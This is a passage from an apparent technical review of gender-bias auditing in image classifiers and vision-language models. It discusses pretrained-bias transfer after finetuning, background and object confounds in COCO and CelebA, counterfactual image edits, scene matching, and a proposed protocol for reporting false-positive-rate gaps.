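A double standard in the labels could produce some of the measured gap even if the classifier doesn't rely on gender. If labellers call men young up to a later age than women, a classifier with a single cutoff between those two ages will predict "old" for some men labelled young and "young" for some women labelled old. These errors go in the same direction as the bias that Salman and colleagues planted.

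The double standard can't be the whole explanation, because the classifiers built from the biased and unbiased models were finetuned on the same labels and still differed. But the unbiased model was pretrained on 2,500 young men and 2,500 old women, compared with 1,000 of each for the biased model, so it had more opportunity to learn the labellers' separate cutoffs. Part of the difference between the classifiers may reflect how well each had learned those cutoffs.

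The network could also be responsible. Salman and colleagues used ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. When they repeated the yellow-square experiment with other networks, updating every layer, those networks all seemed to retain less of the bias than ResNet-18 did.

Wang and Russakovsky's explanation is at best incomplete, and developers can't assume that full finetuning on balanced data always removes a pretrained gender bias. Repeating Salman's design with Eyeglasses instead of Young, on both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, would show how much of the conflict comes from the attribute and how much from the network.

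### Associations before and after finetuning

In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, Ranjit and colleagues measured models' features instead of their errors. They tested six pretrained models, including MoCo, SimCLR and CLIP, to see whether the models' associations between gender and objects persisted after finetuning on COCO or Open Images.

For COCO, they selected 206 images by hand and sorted them into 13 small sets, such as surfboards alone, surfboards with a man and surfboards with a woman. They then proceeded as follows:

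1. Convert every image into features with the pretrained model.
2. Compute the average similarity between pairs of sets, for example between surfboards alone and surfboards with a man.
3. Finetune the model and compute the similarities again.
4. Rank the pairs by similarity before and after finetuning, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

They call this correlation the Bias Transfer Score. A score of 1 means finetuning left the order of the pairs unchanged, and a score near 0 means the old order does not help predict the new one.

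| Pretrained model | Score after finetuning on COCO | Score after finetuning on Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| CLIP | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| SimCLR | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| BiT (a ResNet-50 trained on a larger version of ImageNet) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| MoCo | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

Five of the six models retained less of their original order after finetuning on Open Images than after finetuning on COCO, which is much smaller. This agrees with Wang and Russakovsky's CelebA finding that more finetuning data tends to overwrite what a model learned earlier. However, the two columns also use different test images.

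The differences between models are less certain. Judging by the COCO scores and their p-values, each correlation appears to have been computed from only nine pairs. Rough 95% intervals are 0.5 to 0.97 for CLIP and −0.4 to 0.8 for MoCo, so the two overlap. Ranjit and colleagues conclude that models trained with labels on large datasets retain more of their bias than self-supervised ones such as MoCo. But SimCLR is also self-supervised, and its score is close to CLIP's.

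The score can also stay high when a gender difference disappears, because it compares the order of all the pairs, not just women with men. Before finetuning, BiT's features for cars alone were closer to its features for cars with men than to its features for cars with women. After finetuning, the two similarities were about equal, but the overall score was still about 0.8.

Another test in the same paper shows how much depends on the object. Ranjit and colleagues measured whether pictures of men were closer to a given object, and pictures of women closer to fashion accessories. A positive number means that the features follow this stereotype. The results are for models finetuned on Open Images:

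| Pretrained model | Surfboard, before | Surfboard, after | Car, before | Car, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 0.44 | −0.12 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| SimCLR | 0.15 | −0.27 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.09 | −0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| CLIP | 1.03 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| BiT | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Testing MoCo only with surfboards would suggest that finetuning removed the association, but the association was almost unchanged for cars. In ResNet-50 and SimCLR, it became stronger for cars and reversed for surfboards.

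None of these numbers measures how often a finetuned classifier makes mistakes. The sets are also very small, and choosing the pictures by hand probably made them clearer but less typical. For surfboards, Ranjit and colleagues kept only pictures with a beach setting.

### Evidence on newer models

Wang and Russakovsky finetuned several pretrained models on the same CelebA or COCO images and compared their false positive rates for women and men. ResNet-50, MoCo and SimCLR all date from 2020 or earlier, and no audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat this comparison with current vision models.

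In the closest recent study, *From Global to Local* (2025), Ramos, Hirota and colleagues measured bias in 29 versions of CLIP and chose ten with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each one to a language model through a small network and trained only that network. They then tested the combined systems on describing images and answering questions about them, partly with COCO images.

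The study compared bias before and after this training in 28 ways, using different measures, tasks and groups, and found no statistically significant correlations. The strongest was 0.61, between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias in the finished system. But with only ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

This result suggests that freezing a pretrained model does not always preserve its bias. Ramos and colleagues suggest that training pulled all the systems towards the same language model. The average similarity between the models' features rose from 0.940 to 0.994, leaving little room for differences in bias. This convergence may not happen when a developer adds only a simple classifier to a frozen model.

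The ranking of models also depended on the pictures. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on images with guitars. Across the 29 models, gender bias on the full set had almost no correlation with bias on sports images (−0.01), but a correlation of 0.59 with bias on watermarked photographs. The choice of test images can therefore matter as much for newer models as the choice of attributes did for ResNet-50.

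Studies that use models without further training find clearer evidence of bias. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that biases in the features of CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, carry over to searches for matching images and text. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) used a larger version of CLIP to recognise people's professions in FACET and found significant gender differences for 19 of the 42 professions. An auditor who tested only one profession could again have concluded either that the model was biased or that it was not.

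Other recent papers cover only part of the question. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) finetuned a ResNet-50 on CelebA and found that it performed better when pretrained on ImageNet than when trained from scratch. The pretrained model was still less robust than a generative classifier, which learns what images of each class look like. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a large self-supervised vision model and analyzes its fairness across regions and income groups, but not between women and men.

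*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) notes that many developers now keep CLIP and similar models frozen and use only their features. Wang and Russakovsky updated every layer and describe their results as an upper bound on what finetuning can change. A developer who trains only a final layer should therefore expect less of a pretrained bias to disappear.

The CelebA part of the audit would be small enough to repeat with a newer architecture. With one Gendered model, three Control models, 11 attributes and five runs for each model and attribute, it would take 220 finetuning runs on 1,024 images, plus the search for suitable training settings. Adding runs with a frozen model would show whether the same four attributes are affected when developers use only its features.

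## Testing whether the score reflects gender or something else in the image

The photos of women and men in an audit differ in more than gender. In COCO, men are more often small figures on a sports field, while women are more often close to the camera or in a kitchen. A classifier that makes more mistakes on kitchen photos will therefore make more mistakes on photos of women, even if the people in them have no effect on its output.

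A confounding feature is something other than gender, such as a kitchen in the background, that differs between images of women and men and affects the model's output. Even if grass appears more often in images of one gender, it distorts the score for chairs only if it changes the classifier's answers about chairs.

### What predicts the gender label in COCO

Meister and colleagues measured how much COCO's images of women and men differ. They trained a ResNet-50 to predict the gender label derived from each image's captions, then hid part of every image and trained it again on what was left. If the classifier still did better than chance (an AUC above 50%), the remaining part had to differ between the two groups.

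| What the classifier could use | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's outline blacked out | 79.6% |
| A list of the objects in the image | 75.4% |
| The person's silhouette | 74.8% |
| The background, with a black rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| A rectangle marking the person's size and position | 58.0% |
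| The image's average colour | 58.0% |

When the person is in view, the background adds almost nothing to the classifier's performance. When a rectangle covers the person, the classifier still picks out the woman's image in about 71 of every 100 random pairs of one woman and one man. An image's average colour, which is just three numbers for red, green and blue, can also help predict the gender label. Meister and colleagues think this is because many men appear on grass, while many women appear close up and have lighter skin. People labelled female fill 18% of the image on average, compared with 13% for people labelled male.

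An AUC of 58.0% is a weak signal that matters mainly because it comes from so little information. The background result is more serious, but its size is uncertain. Smith and colleagues also blacked out the people in COCO and got an AUC of only 63.4%. Their classifier was probably weaker overall, since it reached 71.9% on unaltered images. Some of the signal may also come from caption writers who guessed a person's gender from the scene.

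Meister and colleagues conclude that nobody can simply remove these cues. There are too many of them, and ten of COCO's 80 object categories, chosen at random, are enough to predict gender with an AUC of 58.0%. The cues are also part of what an object classifier needs to learn. The team tested an existing method that trains a network to erase signs of gender, and 76.8% of the pixels it erased were in the background. A high share is unsurprising because most of a typical photo is background, but the method erased about a fifth of the background on average, which could easily include the chair or table the classifier is supposed to find.

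These results show only that the images differ. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier trained for another task may not pick up the differences, or may pick them up without causing harm.

### Altering the images and recomputing the score

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, tested whether features other than gender, such as objects and background, change bias scores. They used four photo datasets with human gender labels: COCO with the crowd labels from 2021, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. On a COCO sample with equal numbers of women and men, they predicted gender with 76.3% accuracy from the detected objects alone. Accuracy was 60.9% from the background, 56.3% from colour and 51.0% from brightness. Objects were also the best predictor in the other three datasets.

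They then altered the test photos in four ways, each at three strengths. They blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the detected objects other than people, blurred everything except the person, shifted the colours, or changed the brightness. They avoided AI image editors, which could have added new stereotypes. People who looked at 200 of the most strongly altered photos almost always identified the same gender as before.

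The study tested six generative models with questions such as "Is the person in this image selfish?" Their bias score is the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. The study also tested five versions of CLIP and similar models on retrieving the photos that best matched phrases such as "a photo of a doctor". Their score, MaxSkew, is the logarithm of the ratio of the more common gender's share of the top 1,000 results to one half, so it is zero when men and women appear equally often.

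For each alteration, Hirota and colleagues calculated:

relative change = 100 × |original score − new score| ÷ |original score|

Two of the models gave these results on COCO:

| Model | Alteration | Original score | New score | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 10% of objects masked | 0.126 | 0.112 | 11.6% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | Background slightly blurred | 0.126 | 0.142 | 14.3% |
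| LLaVA-OneVision | 10% of objects masked | −1.1 points | −1.5 points | 31.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Background slightly blurred | −1.1 points | −3.0 points | 165.8% |

The CLIP figures are averages over five samples of photos, so the last column cannot be calculated exactly from the other two. Across all four datasets, masking 10% of the objects changed this CLIP model's score by 16.6% on average.

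Changing the brightness usually had little effect on the scores. This is a useful control because brightness barely predicts gender in three of the four datasets. If any alteration could change the scores, changing the brightness should have done so too.

Hirota and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks often measure a model's response to other features of the image instead of its gender bias, but their results support only part of this conclusion.

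### How far the argument holds

A small shift produces a large relative change when the original score is close to zero. LLaVA-OneVision's 166% change is a shift of about two percentage points. The same shift would change the 46-point gap for eyebags by only 4%. Hirota and colleagues excluded generative models whose original gap was below half a point, but many of the remaining gaps were only one or two points.

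The CLIP figures also look smaller in absolute terms. A score of 0.126 means that roughly 567 of the top 1,000 photos show one gender. Masking objects reduces this to about 559, and blurring the background raises it to about 576.

The direction of the changes is harder to explain. In all 20 combinations of CLIP-type model and dataset, masking 10% of the objects lowered the score and slightly blurring the background raised it. If the background were the main source of the measured bias, blurring it should have lowered the score. Blurring may make the models rely more on the person, in which case the scores for the original photos understated the models' response to gender. The black boxes may have made photos harder to match with any phrase, making the search results more random and therefore more balanced. The study can't confirm either explanation, but it gives no reason to assume that the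 true bias is smaller than the measured one.

None of these models was a finetuned classifier. A model finetuned to recognise chairs may learn to ignore most of the scene, or may learn that living rooms contain chairs and rely heavily on the room as a cue. The study's percentages therefore don't apply to an audit like Wang and Russakovsky's, but its method can still be used there.

Masking needs care because it can make the task itself harder. A black box over half a chair causes misses that have nothing to do with gender. The false positive rate avoids this problem because it uses only images without chairs. However, the classifier saw no black boxes during finetuning, so they may affect its predictions in unpredictable ways.

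A gap caused by context can also harm people. If a classifier makes more mistakes in kitchens and users upload photos much like those in COCO, women will still get more wrong results than men. A developer can use the original score to estimate how often a product will fail for each group, but needs another test to find out whether the model would treat a man in the same kitchen differently. The remedy for a gap caused by kitchens is more photos of kitchens, while a gap caused by gender may require another pretrained model.

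Two of the study's conclusions do apply to this audit. An auditor cannot determine what caused the original gap from the gap alone, and a ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable. On FACET, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased generative model to the second most biased when Hirota and colleagues masked more objects. The original ranking already meant little, because Qwen2-VL's gap was 0.65 points and the next two models' gaps were 0.68 and 0.72.

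They recommend reporting the average relative change alongside each bias score, which is sensible. They also suggest combining the two into one number:

combined score = bias × (1 + α × relative change)

α sets how heavily to penalise instability. In the paper's example, a model with a bias of 0.05 and a 10% change is "more reliably unbiased" than one with a bias of 0.03 and a 50% change. But a 50% change takes the second model's bias to 0.045 at most, still below 0.05. The formula ranks the first model ahead only if α is greater than 2. Reporting the bias and the change separately, with the change in percentage points, is clearer.

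### Hair and make-up in face photos

CelebA's aligned face crops remove much of the background but leave hair, make-up and lighting, which can strongly affect face software. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) attributes face recognition's lower accuracy on women mainly to hairstyles, make-up, and the size and shape of faces.

Researchers can separate the effects of gender and other features by varying them one at a time. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) did this with grids of artificial faces that differed in features such as hair length and skin tone. Its measurements of bias in two gender classifiers differed from those made with ordinary photos.

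The most relevant recent test uses real CelebA photos and Blond Hair, one of Wang and Russakovsky's 11 tasks. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an AI image editor to change the features that make a face look male or female, such as the jawline and facial hair, while keeping the rest of the photo the same. They made 720 edited photos, and five people rejected those that looked wrong, which left 230. Five others judged that the apparent sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of these, and that hair colour and smiling had stayed the same in 96.0%.

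Jung and colleagues then counted how often a classifier changed its answer about blond hair between the original and edited photos. In a separate test, they edited only the length of the hair:

| How they trained the classifier | Answers changed by the sex edit | Answers changed by the hair-length edit | Gap between women and men on real photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 10.3% | 15.3% | 47.1 points |
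| To respond alike to both versions of a face | 2.5% | 20.4% | 51.0 points |
| As above, while also imitating the normal classifier | 4.4% | 10.9% | 13.2 points |

The last column gives the larger of two gaps, the one in false positives or the one in false negatives.

Editing facial features barely changed the second classifier's output, so an auditor who edited only faces would have approved it. But it had the largest gap of the three classifiers on real photos, apparently because it had come to rely more on hair length.

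Jung and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the gap between women and men has an upper limit if a classifier's answers don't depend on the sex-related features. That limit depends on how much the answers change with features that are only correlated with sex, such as hair length. The gap can therefore remain large if the classifier still relies on those correlated features.

The 10.3% in the table includes any effect of make-up, because the editor tended to remove make-up when it made a woman's face look male, and the reviewers had instructions not to reject photos for this. With 230 photos, its margin of error is about four percentage points. A shorter haircut also leaves less blond hair in the picture, which is a legitimate reason for some answers to change. The table's percentages count changes in both directions, so they don't measure the difference in false positive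 rates, which could be zero if equal numbers of answers changed each way.

Jung and colleagues treat hair length as separate from sex, but people who label a stranger's gender from a photo rely partly on hair. In an audit based on perceived gender, long hair is arguably part of what the label means. The auditor has to decide whether to treat it that way before the test, because the decision determines whether a gap caused by hair length counts as gender bias.

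Make-up complicates testing on Bags Under Eyes because concealer hides eyebags, so it can change the correct answer as well as the classifier's prediction. Too few men in CelebA have the Heavy Makeup label to compare them with women who have it. An auditor could compare women without the label with similar men, but the result would apply only to those women.

Image editors can also reproduce stereotypes in their training data. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) presents an editing method that almost never added a beard to a woman in CelebA, because the combination is rare there. Edits may also damage one group's photos more than the other's, which is why *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) measures unwanted changes separately for women and men. If edits blur women's faces more, a classifier might change its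 answers because of the blur.

### Editing the person in a COCO scene

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested finetuned COCO classifiers with edited photos. The closest work is GenSynth, which Smith and colleagues released in 2023. They took COCO photos of one person and used an AI editor to make a female and a male version of each, changing only the area inside the person's bounding box. An automatic filter kept 3,973 of 11,541 scenes.

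Smith and colleagues tested CLIP on original photos and on edited pairs with identical backgrounds, using gender-neutral captions as search queries. CLIP's MaxSkew for the top 25 results was 0.27 on the original photos and 0.23 on the edited pairs. The researchers conclude that measurements of gender bias are largely due to the background and other associations, but most of the score remained after they made the backgrounds identical.

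Choosing 25 photos at random gives a score of about 0.14, because chance usually favors one gender by a few photos. But a model that ignored the person would rank the two versions of each scene next to each other, so its top 25 would include at most 13 photos of one gender, for a score of about 0.04. CLIP scored far above 0.04, so it must have responded to the edited people or to flaws that the editor introduced.

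In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found bias after controlling for the scene. They edited only the faces in 48 photos of people in six occupations, making ten versions of each photo that varied in race and gender. When they asked generative models to compare two versions, the models tended to pick the man as the higher earner and the woman as the safer person to approach.

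The scene still seemed to affect the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's salary estimates differed less by gender on the edited photos than on an earlier set of ordinary photos. The distance from the overall pattern of answers was 44% smaller for women and 59% smaller for men. But the two sets show different people, so the scene may not explain the whole reduction.

Edited pairs would be especially useful for COCO, where the gaps are small. Suppose an auditor runs a chair classifier on both versions of 1,000 scenes without chairs. It wrongly detects a chair only in the female version of 18 scenes and only in the male version of 9, a gap of 0.9 percentage points. The margin of error is only about one point because scenes where both versions get the same answer add almost no noise. With separate photos of 1,000 women and 1,000 men and a false positive rate near 10%, the margin would be about 2.6 points.

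The auditor should check the edits before trusting this result. A bounding box around someone seated on a sofa includes part of the sofa, which the editor may turn into something that looks like a chair. Smith and colleagues also warn that the editor can exaggerate gender, for instance by adding pink clothes or beards.

### Comparing women and men in similar scenes

Matching compares existing images of women and men in similar settings, so it doesn't need artificial ones. This fits the advice from Meister and colleagues to report errors by scene as well as by gender.

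Dining table is a good candidate, since tables go with kitchens and other indoor scenes. Suppose a classifier produces these results on images without a dining table:

| | Women wrongly flagged | Men wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor images | 132 of 600 (22%) | 54 of 300 (18%) |
| Outdoor images | 8 of 400 (2%) | 14 of 700 (2%) |
| All images | 140 of 1,000 (14.0%) | 68 of 1,000 (6.8%) |

The overall gap is 7.2 points, but it is only 4 points indoors and zero outdoors. The auditor can match the groups by randomly selecting 300 indoor and 400 outdoor images for each gender. The expected rates in the matched images are 10.6% for women and 8.9% for men, a gap of 1.7 points. About three quarters of the original gap therefore came from women appearing indoors more often. With only 700 images per group, however, the margin of error is about three points, so the remaining 1.7 points could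 be due to chance.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes a weighting method that keeps every image. The method weights the whole population to match a group's mix of scenes, then compares the group's result with the weighted result. In the example, the classifier flags 20.7% of all indoor images and 2% of all outdoor ones. Women's images are 60% indoor, so their expected rate is 0.6 × 20.7% + 0.4 × 2%, or 13.2%. Their actual rate is 0.8 percentage points higher. Men's expected rate is 7.6%, and their actual rate is 0.8 percentage points lower.

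The method was tested on simulated data and US census records, not on images, and its results are meant to be reported alongside the ordinary gap. It can't show whether a classifier does badly on indoor scenes because they are difficult or because it had too few of them in training. In the second case, the weighting would explain away a gap that the developer could fix with more data.

Matching on too many features is also a mistake. Pfohl and colleagues show that if the features nearly determine which group someone belongs to, controlling for them can make almost any difference disappear. A model can predict the gender label from full COCO images with an AUC of 93.4%, so an auditor who matched on everything visible would be controlling for gender itself. It is reasonable to match on scene and the person's size in the frame, but not on clothing or hair if they count as signs of gender.

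COCO has bounding boxes for measuring size but no scene labels. Smith and colleagues offer a way to create them. They removed gendered words from the captions, converted the remaining text into numerical features and used an algorithm to sort the images into 20 groups. Men were overrepresented in the sports groups, and women in kitchens, bathrooms, streets and parks. An auditor could match images within these groups.

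Matching can also help explain differences between pretrained models. Wang and Russakovsky's chair classifier had a slightly larger gap when they built it from Places than from MoCo. Places is a scene-recognition model, so it may respond more strongly to the room than to the person. If the difference disappeared on matched images, gender would be an unlikely explanation for it.

### A protocol for reporting the score

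An auditor could combine these tests as follows:

1. List the likely confounding features before computing any scores. For COCO, these include the scene and the person's size. For CelebA, they include lighting and, depending on the definition of gender, hair and make-up.
2. Compute the FPR difference on the original test images, then on images matched for those features. Report how many images the matching removed.
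3. Blur the backgrounds, or mask objects other than the target, and compute the score again. Change the brightness as a control, and check that the AUC has not fallen much.
4. Have people relabel a sample of the images, including the false positives, to find errors in the attribute, object and gender labels.
5. Repeat all this for several attributes and objects, with every pretrained model on the same images.
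6. Report the range of results beside the original score, in percentage points.

For the dining table example, the report might look like this (all the figures are invented):

| Test | FPR difference | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 7.2 points | 0.86 |
| Matched by scene | 1.7 points | 0.85 |
| Background blurred | 2.4 points | 0.81 |
| Brightness changed | 7.0 points | 0.86 |
| Labels corrected | 6.3 points | 0.87 |

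The auditor would report a gap of 7.2 points and note that it ranges from 1.7 to 7.2 across the tests. Matching and blurring both reduce the gap sharply, but the brightness test does not, so the scene probably accounts for most of it. If blurring had lowered the AUC to 0.65, the auditor would need to disregard the blurring result, because a classifier that performs poorly can show a small gap without being fair.

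The range is not a confidence interval, and each row needs its own margin of error. The range also covers only the features the auditor thought to test. When comparing pretrained models, the most useful result is whether their order stays the same in every row. If a model has the larger gap on the original images but the smaller gap on matched images, it is not clearly the worse choice.
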